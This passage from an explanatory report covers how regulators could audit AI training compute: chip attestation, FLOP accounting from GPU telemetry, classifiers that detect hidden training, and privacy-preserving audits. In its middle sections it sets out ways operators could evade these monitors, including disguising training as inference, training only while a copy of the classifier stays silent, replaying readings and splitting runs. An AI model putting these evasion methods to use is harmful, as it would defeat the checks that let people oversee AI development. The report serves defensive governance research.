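With 30 checks a month, the auditor would have a 96% chance of catching a chip that spent a tenth of its time on other firmware. This figure assumes the chip must reply before the operator can restart it, so the auditor has to set a deadline of seconds, not hours.

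Baker and colleagues include such random, rapid checks among their options, and note that these may be impossible where the data centre has no outside connection. Their other options are:

- *Permanent secure boot.* Many chips let their owner turn secure boot off. The vendor could issue a firmware update that removes the choice. Vendors of other devices have tried this, and some of their versions had exploitable flaws.
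- *A tamper counter in hardware.* The counter would go up with every clock cycle that the chip ran without properly signed firmware, and nobody could turn it back. This is the most direct evidence, but it needs a new chip.
- *A password in memory.* The auditor sends the chip an encrypted password at start-up, and the firmware keeps it in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If the chip can return the password a month later, it has had power throughout. The operator would have to report every restart, and in a fleet of 10,000 there would be plenty of innocent ones.
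- *Measurement from outside the chip.* An electricity meter could show that a machine ran continuously, though not which firmware it ran.

For an audit of existing accelerators, random checks are the most practical choice, because the others need new firmware, new hardware or extra equipment. The auditor would need the right to start a check without asking the operator first.

### When the auditor doesn't trust the chip's designer

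All of this depends on the chip itself being trustworthy, which researchers commonly assume. *PAL*M* (2026), for example, presents a method for proving facts about how someone trained or used an AI model. It treats the H100's hardware as trusted and excludes physical attacks. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls NVIDIA's protections strong but notes that they require trust in the vendor's keys. It avoids those keys by trying to recognise a card from small differences in its timing, but this identifies the physical card and its network location, not its firmware.

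Two rival states would find it harder to trust the chip designer, which might be working with the operator. Baker and colleagues consider this problem worst when the operator also keeps the chips in its own buildings. An inspector that uses its own hardware can buy it from suppliers it trusts, or run the same calculation on hardware from several manufacturers and compare the results.

The most immediate difficulty is who holds the keys. If the designer secretly kept copies of the keys in its chips, it could sign a valid attestation report for a chip running different firmware. It can also sign new firmware whenever it likes. For the second problem, Baker and colleagues propose revoking the designer's signing key, which might allow a chosen inspector to take over the approval of firmware. Revocation is standard in cryptographic systems, but it doesn't help with copied device keys until somebody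 discovers the copying. An operator might also object that an inspector with sole control of approvals could block security updates or sign a backdoor. Requiring signatures from both sides would deal with that, but it would slow updates.

A dishonest designer could also publish false performance figures. Suppose it claimed that its accelerator was half as fast as it really was. An auditor who saw 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation for 40 days would calculate about $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP when the true total was $1.4 \times 10^{25}$.

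Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a new chip with known ones, which gives an approximate answer. The comparison would expose the false claim only if the chip ran at full speed during the test, and a dishonest designer could hide a faster mode. The precise method is to calculate the peak rate from the circuits. An H100 has 132 active multiprocessors, each doing up to 4,096 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers. At about 1.83 billion cycles per second, that comes to $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second, in line with the advertised figure. An inspector would count the arithmetic units under a microscope and measure the clock speed separately, for instance from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

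Inspectors could use the same electron microscope to look for hidden circuits. The chip industry already investigates failures and patent disputes by removing a chip's layers one by one and imaging each. Inspectors would then have to show that the chip matches the layout the designer disclosed, that the layout matches the design, and that the design contains no backdoor.

The number of chips inspectors must destroy depends on what they suspect. A backdoor in the standard design would be in every chip, so a handful would be enough. If the designer had doctored only one chip in 20, inspectors would need a random sample of 59 for a 95% chance of including at least one doctored chip. At $30,000 each, those 59 chips would cost about $1.8 million, a modest sum for an agreement between states.

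Speed is a bigger problem, since a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues propose using a separate chip for each layer and scanning all the layers at once. But if a doctored chip differed in only one layer, inspectors would need 59 specimens of every layer to have the same chance of finding it. That could require 5,900 chips, more than half of this operator's stock. Inspectors could avoid most of the cost by scanning only the part of the chip that handles security, as Baker and colleagues also suggest.

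Even a scan of the circuits may not be enough, because in secure boot some of the firmware measures itself. If the first program to run is malicious, it can report a false hash for everything that follows. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest also scanning the memory that holds this program. That memory is small and permanent, so inspectors could in principle read its contents from the chip and compare them with the code the designer disclosed.

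All these steps are technically conceivable, but together they amount to a large inspection programme. Baker and colleagues describe several of them as ambitious.

### How far to rely on security features in current chips

Attestation is only as reliable as the hardware that protects its keys. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that the relevant features in the current and next generation of AI chips "appear unlikely to be robust", based partly on the record of similar products. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high-level security certificate.

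They also see structural reasons for weak security. Security can slow a chip down or delay its release, and one expert told them that it is difficult to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for it. The conflict is especially sharp in an accelerator because the same chip does the AI work and provides the evidence about it. The operator also has physical control of the chip.

Baker and colleagues mention that breaking the iPhone's secure boot was common in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that haven't been updated for years. They also allow that existing accelerator features may be secure enough. Their claim is a judgement about likelihood, not a test result.

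One of their criticisms now looks too strong. They write that leading AI chips such as NVIDIA's have no region devoted exclusively to security, and point to the GPU System Processor, which has a broader purpose. But according to the Linux kernel documentation, the Foundation Security Processor is dedicated to security and runs independently of the host. It also handles ordinary settings, so it may be less narrow than the experts would like, but it is much closer to what they recommended.

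Outside testing has also increased. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, researchers from IBM and Ohio State University read the entire 16-megabyte space containing an H100's control registers, as a hostile host might. In confidential-computing mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, so the chip's firewall was working. Another 1,042 returned other values, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these exposed anything sensitive, because NVIDIA hasn't documented them.

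The researchers also found that the chip and the driver encrypt the contents of commands but leave most of the bookkeeping data readable. A hostile host could change some of that data, which might cause commands to run out of order, repeat or disappear. In an audit, a missing command could be a request for a reading. The weakness is in how data travels, not in the attestation keys. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

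NVIDIA's own practices seem to have improved, though its public statements conflict. Baker and colleagues found that it paid no rewards to outsiders who reported flaws. Barlow (2025), in *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program*, announced a bug bounty scheme that July. Intigriti, which runs the scheme, includes a software toolkit for GPU applications in its listing. Yet NVIDIA still says on its vulnerability-reporting page that it has no bug bounty. An auditor would have to ask whether the scheme covers GPU firmware.

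Published physical attacks have weakened the trusted execution environments of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, according to Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025), its response to one set of findings, that it considers such attacks out of scope. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix.

That may be reasonable for a cloud customer, who mostly worries about intruders and dishonest administrators and can choose a provider with guarded buildings. In a compute audit, the operator owns the building and may be the attacker, so the auditor cares most about the case that the vendors exclude. The later evidence supports Baker and colleagues on this point.

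Attestation can still be useful, because a commercial operator would take a large risk by tampering with hundreds of chips when an inspector might examine any of them. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, because no hardware can completely resist a determined state. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls for the whole data centre, so that outsiders could check both the chips and who had been near them. He adds that much of the technology exists as separate pieces, but that governments can't require it until someone writes precise standards.

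## Calculating compute use from telemetry

An auditor who is satisfied that the accelerators and their firmware are genuine still has only percentages, clock speeds and timestamps. To turn them into FLOP, it multiplies four numbers:

$$C = P \times U \times t \times N$$

$C$ is the total compute, $P$ is the peak rate of one accelerator in FLOP per second, $U$ is the average utilisation, $t$ is the active time in seconds and $N$ is the number of accelerators. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) uses the same formula in a proposal for auditing cloud providers.

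| Term | Where it comes from | An easy mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate | The vendor's specification | Taking the rate for the wrong number format |
| Utilisation | Telemetry | Taking "GPU utilisation", which measures time and not arithmetic |
| Active seconds | Cluster logs | Subtracting idle time twice |
| Number of accelerators | Inventory | Counting the partitions of one chip as separate chips |

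Suppose that 10,000 accelerators, each with a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, run for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

$$10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (7.8 \times 10^{6}) \times 10^{4} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is about three times the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$. The total would be $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ at 30% utilisation and $3.9 \times 10^{25}$ at 50%.

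A mistake about the number format causes a larger error. The peak of $10^{15}$ is roughly the H100's rate for 16-bit numbers. If the chips were doing 8-bit arithmetic, the total would double to $6.2 \times 10^{25}$. Peak rates can differ by much more than that between formats. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) list the A100's peak rates, which run from 19.5 trillion operations per second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 624 trillion for 8-bit integers. They also point out that integer operations aren't FLOP, so a rule should specify whether they count. The American executive order of 2023 counted both integer and floating-point operations.

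Idle time causes smaller errors. Suppose the accelerators were busy for 72 of the 90 days, at 50% utilisation. Their average utilisation over all 90 days is 40%. An auditor who multiplies the 40% by only the 72 busy days removes the idle time twice and gets $2.5 \times 10^{25}$, which is a fifth too low.

For a real fleet, with several accelerator models and many kinds of work, calculating compute for each chip and interval and then adding up the results is safer because it keeps missing readings visible instead of hiding them in an average. In the example, if readings were missing for 13% of the chips' time, the chips could have done $10^{25}$ FLOP in the gaps by running at full speed.

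### Utilisation from two counters

NVIDIA has published a method for measuring the utilisation term. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, wanted to find wasted capacity in the company's own clusters, but an auditor could use the same calculation. They multiply tensor activity, $A$, by the chip's clock speed as a share of its maximum:

$$U \approx A \times \frac{f}{f_{\max}}$$

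The second factor corrects for clock speed, which tensor activity does not measure. If the matrix circuits are busy in half the cycles and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, utilisation is 40%.

The auditor has to choose $f_{\max}$ to match the peak rate. An H100's clock can go up to about 1.98 billion cycles per second, but the advertised peak assumes about 1.83 billion. Using the advertised peak but dividing by the higher number would make the total about 8% too low.

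Pedersen and colleagues tested the method on H100s and the newer GB200 by multiplying matrices of known size. The estimates came within 3 percentage points of the utilisation calculated from the matrix sizes, or within 2 points after correcting for padding. They also compared the estimates with what the training software reported for 608 real jobs on H100s, and found a correlation of 0.78.

That correlation looks mediocre, but the software's figures were sometimes wrong. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54% utilisation, which seemed to be among the best in the fleet, while the counters showed 26%. The software had counted the model's operations with a formula that didn't fit the model's design. An auditor should therefore be wary of taking utilisation from a developer's own training logs, even if the developer is honest.

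The method is also imprecise because NVIDIA's software reports tensor activity as an average over each interval but clock speed as a single snapshot, and the clock can change by hundreds of megahertz several times a second. These errors should largely cancel out over 90 days.

The method also omits operations done on the chip's general-purpose arithmetic units. This hardly matters in ordinary AI work, because an H100's matrix circuits do 16 times as many operations per cycle. But an operator could use the general-purpose units to keep a run out of the tensor counters. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would need about 187 days to do $10^{25}$ FLOP that way. This is very inefficient, but it fits within a year, so the auditor should also read the counters for those units.

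### What the hardware did and what the model needed

The counters measure the operations the chips carried out. A developer describing a training run usually reports the smaller number of operations the model's mathematics required. Baker and colleagues call these hardware FLOP and model FLOP, respectively.

Model FLOP can be estimated from the size of the model and the amount of data. The unit of data is the token, which is a word or part of a word. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) uses the standard estimate for running a model: two operations per token for each parameter that the model uses. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as many operations again. The estimate for training is therefore

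$$C_{\text{model}} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. This estimate leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention adds little compute for short texts but a lot for very long ones.

Most of the difference between the two counts comes from recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard some and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count from six operations to eight, or 1.33 hardware operations for each model operation.

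Padding adds to the hardware FLOP count because the chip multiplies matrices in fixed-size tiles and fills incomplete tiles with zeros. In Pedersen and colleagues' tests, this added 2% to 5% on average for large matrices, but more than 50% for some small ones. Work that the developer repeats after a crash also counts as hardware FLOP.

A ratio of 1.5 is therefore high but plausible. At that ratio, the $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP that the 10,000 accelerators carried out correspond to about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ model FLOP. Both figures exceed the EU's threshold, so the choice of unit makes no difference here.

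The choice between hardware FLOP and model FLOP would matter for a shorter run. In 35 days the same fleet would do $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ hardware FLOP, which is over the threshold, but only $0.8 \times 10^{25}$ model FLOP, which is under it.

Each unit has a drawback for regulators. An auditor can check a limit on hardware FLOP directly from telemetry, but the limit penalises a developer that recomputes to save memory over a rival that trains an identical model without recomputing. A limit on model FLOP treats the two equally, but the auditor then needs to know the ratio of hardware to model FLOP, and an operator close to the limit has a reason to exaggerate it. Under either unit, a hardware total below the limit normally shows compliance, because the model total will be lower still.

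### Compute accounting

The total alone doesn't show whether the operator has declared everything, so the auditor uses compute accounting, which compares the total with the declared workloads. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the aim is for the operator to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to make the comparison. They have external sensors in mind, but the arithmetic is the same with telemetry. Suppose the operator in the example honestly declares one training run of $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ model FLOP.

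**Comparing chip-hours.** The fleet had 21.6 million chip-hours in the 90 days. The auditor calculates how many the declared run would have needed if run efficiently. Baker and colleagues say that training runs commonly reach about 50% of the theoretical maximum in model FLOP. At that rate, the declared run would use 11.5 million chip-hours. That leaves 10.1 million unexplained, enough for a second run of $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

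But there was no second run. The operator appears to have done one only because it recomputed a lot and reached a model FLOP utilization of just 27%. If the auditor assumed 27% instead, a more efficient operator could declare the same run and use the time it saved for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what similar clusters have achieved, and perhaps giving the operator technical help to reach it.

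**Comparing operations.** The auditor starts from the $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ hardware FLOP in the telemetry and limits how many hardware operations the operator may attribute to each declared model operation. With a limit of 1.5, the honest operator can account for all of it. However, an operator that didn't recompute would need only $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ hardware FLOP for the declared run. It could use the remaining $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ for a secret run, just enough to reach the EU's threshold. A limit of 1 would close this gap, but operators would then have to give up recomputation. The problem mostly disappears for inference, which involves no backward pass and normally no recomputation.

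**Comparing patterns.** The auditor checks whether each chip's readings over time look like the workload the operator declared for it. This avoids assumptions about efficiency, but an operator might be able to fit the declared work into fewer hours without changing the pattern. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this kind of comparison with an external current sensor on a single GPU.

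All three comparisons assume that the declared workloads are real, so the auditor also has to check that they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests repeating parts of them in a data centre that both sides trust, which would also help establish the true ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP. The auditor must check that the operator hasn't declared the same run twice, since that run would then account for twice as many operations as it performed. The auditor should also check whether several declared runs were really one. An operator could split a run of $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP into three entries, each below the threshold, and the total would still match the telemetry.

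### How large a hidden run the errors allow

An operator can conceal an undeclared run if the auditor's estimate of total compute is uncertain. If the auditor knows only that utilisation was between 30% and 50%, an operator that reached 50% could declare only the work that matches 30%. The undeclared compute would be $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, more than one and a half times the EU's threshold.

The table treats each source of error separately. Amounts are in units of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

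| What the auditor is unsure about | Possible total | Room for a hidden run | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format: 16-bit or 8-bit | 3.1 to 6.2 | 3.1 | Counter definitions for each format |
| Utilisation, assumed to be 30% to 50% | 2.3 to 3.9 | 1.6 | Counter definitions and complete readings |
| Hardware operations per model operation: 1 to 1.5 | 2.1 to 3.1 (model FLOP) | 1.0 | The operator's code, or repeating part of the run |
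| Utilisation, measured to within 2 points | 3.0 to 3.3 | 0.3 | Tests on more kinds of work |

The vendor could reduce the error most by disclosing exact counter definitions, including the number formats that each counter covers. The auditor can't infer the format from utilisation, because Pedersen and colleagues' measure gives the same reading for any format. The operator's description of its code may not identify the format either, because they found that NVIDIA's software sometimes carries out one format's multiplications on the circuits for another. With clear definitions, the auditor can split the tensor activity by format and apply the right peak rate to each part. If 30% of the activity was 8-bit, for example, the total would be $4.0 \times 10^{25}$.

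Good definitions are enough for this example. Each percentage point of utilisation over the 90 days equals $7.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so a hidden run at the EU's threshold would add about 13 points, far more than the error of a careful measurement.

They aren't enough for longer periods or larger fleets. Over a full year, the same run would add only 3.2 points to the average for 10,000 accelerators. A measurement with an error of plus or minus 2 points could miss $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. An auditor can partly compensate by comparing declared and measured work for each week. That would make it obvious if a secret run took over the whole fleet for a month, but not if it used a small share of every chip's capacity all year. To detect the second kind of run, the auditor would need evidence of what the chips were computing as well as how much.

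### Compute provisioning audits

Avellar and Grunewald have turned the formula into a procedure, called a compute provisioning audit, that they think regulators could introduce within about a year. It would check how much compute a cloud provider supplies to each customer, in case the United States limits what foreign providers with American chips may sell to certain customers. As of July 2026, American export rules didn't directly regulate cloud access, though a bill in Congress would allow them to, and the government could already attach a limit on cloud sales to a chip export licence.

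The provider would do the work in four steps:

1. It gathers its cluster allocation logs and its billing or usage records for the period, linked to each customer's identifier. It adds telemetry, such as utilisation or power draw, where it has any.
2. It calculates each customer's FLOP with the formula.
3. It adds up all the jobs for each customer and checks the result against the total accelerator-hours it billed.
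4. Twice a year, it reports each customer's total, with supporting records, to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs American export controls, or to auditors accredited by BIS. No such accreditation exists yet.

If the provider can't measure utilisation, it may multiply billed hours by a default value or estimate FLOP from power consumption. Neither fallback is very accurate. Pedersen and colleagues describe 35% to 50% as the healthy range for training, yet jobs on a group of NVIDIA's own clusters averaged only about 20% over two weeks. With a default of 40%, the reports for those clusters would have shown about twice the compute they performed, while a customer that reached 50% would have performed a quarter more than its report showed.

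A regulator mainly worried about missing a violation should set the default utilisation near the top of the healthy range. Customers with lower utilisation would then have a reason to supply real measurements.

Power is a poor substitute because the energy an operation uses varies. According to Kimpson and colleagues, it depends on the number format, the voltage, where the data is in memory and the values the chip multiplies, all of which the operator controls.

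The proposal's main weakness is that the provider does every step. The check against billed hours would catch an arithmetic error, but not a provider that kept a customer out of the billing system. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that someone could falsify the records, and rate the method's effectiveness as medium. They also expect customers to split work among several providers, so they suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

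Reporting twice a year is also slow. The fleet in the example would need only 29 days for a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, so the report could arrive five months after the run had finished. That delay is acceptable if the aim is to punish violations, but the report would come too late to stop them.

### Telling training from inference

The accounts can balance even if the operator lies about the kind of work, for example by declaring a training run as inference. The auditor therefore needs a way to tell from the readings what the chips were doing.

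*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether ordinary telemetry is enough to detect hidden training. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre GPU. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. They took nine basic readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. None of these readings directly reveals the model or its data.

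They then built a classifier that takes a majority vote of 400 decision trees. It first classifies a workload as AI or not, and then classifies AI workloads as training or inference. The second step uses patterns over time instead of the absolute levels of power and memory, which differ between chips and are easy to imitate. A single snapshot wouldn't be enough, because on an H100, 101 of 286 non-training workloads had the same balance between arithmetic and memory traffic as training does.

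The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on 30-second readings. It missed about 1% of training and wrongly flagged about 3% of other activity as training. On a fleet of 10,000 accelerators running only inference, it would raise about 300 false alarms at any moment. These would probably be concentrated in a few unusual services, so the auditor could investigate those services instead of hundreds of individual chips.

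#### Disguised training

Nearly half of the training runs, 421 of them, were attempts to fool the classifier. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises, retrained the classifier to recognise them and then invented new ones, until they had 20 families. To estimate how it would cope with a trick it had never seen, they left one family at a time out of its training data:

| Disguise the classifier hadn't seen | Share detected |
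|---|---|
| Training spread over several GPUs | At least 99.6% |
| Training mixed with large amounts of inference | 87% |
| Full training, by an attacker who had studied the classifier | 87% |
| Training at deliberately low utilisation | 59% |
| LoRA training, by an attacker who had studied the classifier | 43% |

The average over all 20 families was 92.2%. LoRA, which had the worst result, updates only a small number of added weights. Developers normally use it to adapt a finished model, so it is more likely to be used to break a rule against modifying an existing model than to hide a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

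Even a detection rate of 43% could be useful over a long run. If the classifier flags 43% of the readings from a hidden run and 3% of innocent ones, the difference will be obvious within days. But the 43% is an average over three variants. If the classifier misses one of them almost every time, collecting more readings won't help detect that variant.

Rahman and Tajdari describe an attacker with access to the classifier as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator. In one trick, the attacker ran its own copy of the classifier and trained its model only while that copy flagged nothing. Such methods evaded detection up to 94% of the time until the researchers retrained the classifier on them. This scenario seems more likely than they suggest, because they have released their classifier publicly. A regulator could train a private version on its own data, but it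 could retrain that version only on tricks it had already caught.

For the same number of tokens, training takes about three times as much computation as inference, and disguising it as inference can't remove the extra energy use. This difference would help an auditor who knew the token count, but the auditor sees only the energy use. An inference service that handled three times as many tokens would use about as much energy as the training run.

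The slowdown from hiding training is a better argument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) identified workloads with an external probe and found that four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. Rahman and Tajdari tested mixtures with up to 20 parts inference to one part training. At ten to one, the example fleet's 29-day run would take more than ten months.

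Rahman and Tajdari conclude that such costs make hiding the largest runs uneconomic. This holds if the inference is only a decoy, but a company with millions of users already runs plenty of real inference and could mix its training into that with much less waste.

#### What the experiment leaves open

Every experiment ran on a single server with at most eight GPUs, whereas the runs that regulators care about use thousands. The traffic between servers may make training at that scale easier to detect, but nobody has shown this. The largest model that Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion parameters. The disguises used standard AI software, so an operator that wrote its own low-level programs might disguise its workload better. Rahman and Tajdari didn't test AMD or Huawei accelerators, TPUs, or inference services with many simultaneous users, which an operator would most likely claim to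 be running.

The classifier worked well on new NVIDIA hardware. When trained on eight of the GPU models and tested on the ninth, it was more than 99% accurate on undisguised work. For now, it is better suited to choosing which machines to inspect than to proving a violation.

#### Whether the readings are true

All these calculations assume that the operator's software passes on the real readings unaltered. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator could invent readings, or replay those of a permitted job while a forbidden one runs. A better classifier wouldn't detect the replay, because recorded readings from real inference look the same as live ones.

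Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need a path from the counters to the report that the operator can't alter, signatures that prevent replays, and attestation of the monitoring software itself. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the protected path and the attested monitoring firmware don't exist yet. Until they do, an auditor should compare the telemetry with at least one source that the operator doesn't control.

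Rahman and Tajdari made a small comparison of this kind, using a smart plug to measure a desktop computer's electricity use during 49 of their workloads. On ordinary work, each extra watt of reported GPU power came with about 0.97 extra watts at the wall. The GPU's power sensor was therefore fairly accurate, at least on a machine whose owner wasn't trying to falsify the readings.

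## Limiting what telemetry reveals about the operator's work

Telemetry that lets an auditor check an operator's declarations can also expose the secrets of the operator and its customers. A continuous record of 10,000 accelerators would show when a training run began, how many chips it used and when it ended, so a competitor could guess when a new model would come out. Daily changes in inference use would show how fast the operator's business was growing. On a cloud provider's machines, the record could also show which customers were expanding or leaving.

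The audit needs very little of this telemetry. Recording 20 metrics a second from each of 10,000 accelerators for 90 days produces about $1.6 \times 10^{12}$ values, but the auditor may need only one total, or a yes-or-no answer on whether the fleet did more than $10^{25}$ FLOP.

### What the readings give away

Detailed GPU measurements can reveal which AI model is running. In *InferNet*, Anwar, Weiss and colleagues (2023) tried to identify a model's architecture (the type and arrangement of its layers) from a summary of its GPU use. The summary included memory use, clock speed, power and an NVIDIA profiling tool's list of the small GPU programs that had run, which showed how long each took but not their order. Each type and size of layer calls a particular GPU program, so the list can help distinguish one architecture from another.

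With the full profile, the classifier identified the correct architecture out of 90 every time, and three features were nearly enough to do the same. Accuracy fell to 75% across different GPU models.

The method would reveal less about an AI developer's work than this result suggests. Eighty of the 90 architectures were image models, and the classifier could choose only among architectures it already knew, which wouldn't include an unpublished design. The method doesn't recover a model's weights. It also needs the names of individual GPU programs, which NVIDIA's ordinary monitoring metrics don't include.

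Coarser readings leak information too. Anwar and colleagues cite earlier work that told 20 models apart with 99% accuracy from traces of memory, processor and GPU use. A competitor with access to ordinary telemetry could also use Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to find out when the operator was training models.

### How NVIDIA restricts the counters

NVIDIA closed its performance counters to ordinary users because of a side channel, which leaks information through how a machine behaves rather than through the data it sends. In 2018 researchers at the University of California, Riverside, showed that one program could spy on another on the same GPU and work out details of a neural network. NVIDIA cites their paper as the reason for the restriction in *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, a support page for developers who run into it.

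Since driver version R610, an administrator can let a particular account read the counters without giving it control of the machine. An operator could set up such an account for an auditor. The permission applies to every GPU that the account can use, so the operator can't limit it to selected chips. Administrators keep full access, so the restriction protects customers from each other but not from the operator.

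Besides turning the counters off, confidential-computing mode gives the data centre's management controllers only information about the chip's general health, according to NVIDIA's *Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. NVIDIA reports that the mode only slightly slows its Blackwell Ultra GPUs when they run a finished model. If more customers turn it on for that reason, auditors will lose usage data from more chips.

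A variant called CC DevTools keeps the encryption but makes the counters readable. According to ACM Queue, the chip's attestation report shows when this variant is on. An auditor might therefore be able to get a signed firmware report and working counters from an H100 in the same session. But NVIDIA offers the variant for debugging, and customers would give up the protection of the ordinary confidential mode. The auditor would have to ask NVIDIA whether the variant is suitable for months of production work.

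### Five ways to send the auditor less

All five methods below assume that the counters are accurate. They differ in what the auditor receives and whom it has to trust.

| Method | What the auditor receives | Whom or what it must trust | How far along it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregated reports | Totals | The operator's arithmetic | Possible today |
| Sealed logs | Hashes, then a few opened entries | The readings as the operator sealed them | Possible in software; sealing in hardware is a proposal |
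| Analysis in a trusted execution environment | A result, and evidence of which program produced it | The processor's maker, and whoever guards the machine | Vendors sell the parts |
| Workload receipts | A signed total or upper limit for each AI model | A monitoring processor beside each accelerator | A rough design |
| Jointly secured cluster | A result that the operator has read first | Its own hardware and staff | Not yet built |

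#### Aggregated reports

The operator can report totals instead of individual readings. One total per chip per day reduces the 1.6 trillion values to 900,000, and one per week for the whole fleet reduces them to 13. The operator can also round the 90-day total to the nearest $10^{24}$ FLOP, which adds an error of at most 0.6 percentage points of utilisation, less than the error of a careful measurement.

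Each reduction removes evidence as well as secrets. Weekly totals, for example, lack the second-by-second patterns that distinguish training from inference.

Totals that are harmless separately can also reveal sensitive information when combined. If the auditor gets one total for all 10,000 chips and another for the 9,800 that one customer doesn't use, it can subtract to find that customer's compute. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions about whether the fleet's total exceeds a threshold would narrow that total to about a thousandth of its possible range. The operator and auditor should therefore agree on the full list of questions before the audit starts.

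#### Sealed logs

With a sealed log, the operator keeps the readings but can't change them later without the auditor noticing. Every hour, the operator adds a random number to the readings, hashes the result and sends the hash to the auditor. The random number stops the auditor from guessing likely readings and checking whether their hash matches. If the auditor later challenges an hour's readings, the operator hands them over with the random number, and the auditor recomputes the hash.

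Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the hashes in secure hardware. The operator could store the log, and investigators would open it only after an incident, as they do with an aircraft's flight recorder. Alternatively, a regulator could receive the log after a delay, when its secrets would have lost much of their value. An operator that fools today's classifier would also risk a better one examining the same log in a few years.

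The auditor can open individual entries if the operator arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, which combines them in pairs, level by level, until a single hash remains. The fleet has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and proving that any one of them belongs to the sealed log takes only 25 further hashes.

A hidden run of $10^{25}$ FLOP at 40% utilisation would use about 32% of those chip-hours. Eight random openings would have a 95% chance of including at least one hour of it. The auditor would still have to recognise that the hour didn't fit the declared work. Opening the log also can't show that a reading was false when the operator sealed it.

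#### Analysis in a trusted execution environment

The operator can also let an agreed program read the whole log inside a trusted execution environment and release only the answer. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for testing AI models. The developer and the auditor load the model, the test data and the test program into the protected environment, which runs the test and signs the result for a public registry. Neither side has to trust the other with its material. In a compute audit, the telemetry log would take the place of the model.

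An ordinary server could analyse the log. At four bytes a value, the log is about six terabytes, which fits on one large drive, and the calculation is mostly multiplication and addition. The accelerators could therefore run in ordinary mode with their counters on, while the analysis ran in a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor.

Vendors already sell most of the parts. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, lists Google Cloud's protected virtual machines and attestation service, but notes that neither Google's nor Amazon's main service for running AI models offers this protection through its API. This gap matters for proving which AI model ran, which is much harder than adding up a log. Ansari cites an earlier judgement that a workload couldn't be checked in detail without seeing the customer's code or data, though the technology is getting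 closer.

#### Workload receipts

A fleet total doesn't show how much compute went into each AI model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a monitoring processor beside each accelerator that signs a receipt for the number of FLOP the accelerator contributed to a result, such as a set of model weights. The processors can add up thousands of these receipts and issue a single receipt showing only that the model took fewer than a certain number of FLOP.

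Adding up operation counts from different chips can count the same work twice. If chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, the true total is 3,000. But if each chip kept only a running sum, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each monitoring processor keep a separate count for every chip that contributed. When new data arrives with its own list of counts, the processor keeps the higher number for each chip. For 10,000 accelerators, the list would take up about 0.3 megabytes.

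This would catch an operator that splits one training run into three declared runs, because the last model's receipt would include the work done on the first two. The operator might try to break the chain by exporting a half-trained model and reloading it as ordinary data. To prevent that, an auditor could inspect incoming data, or the system could delay it, perhaps for months.

An auditor could also use receipts for compute accounting. But the method needs new hardware, and its designers describe such mechanisms as rough sketches. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside project to develop a working version of their whole system would cost $10 million to $100 million.

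#### A jointly secured cluster

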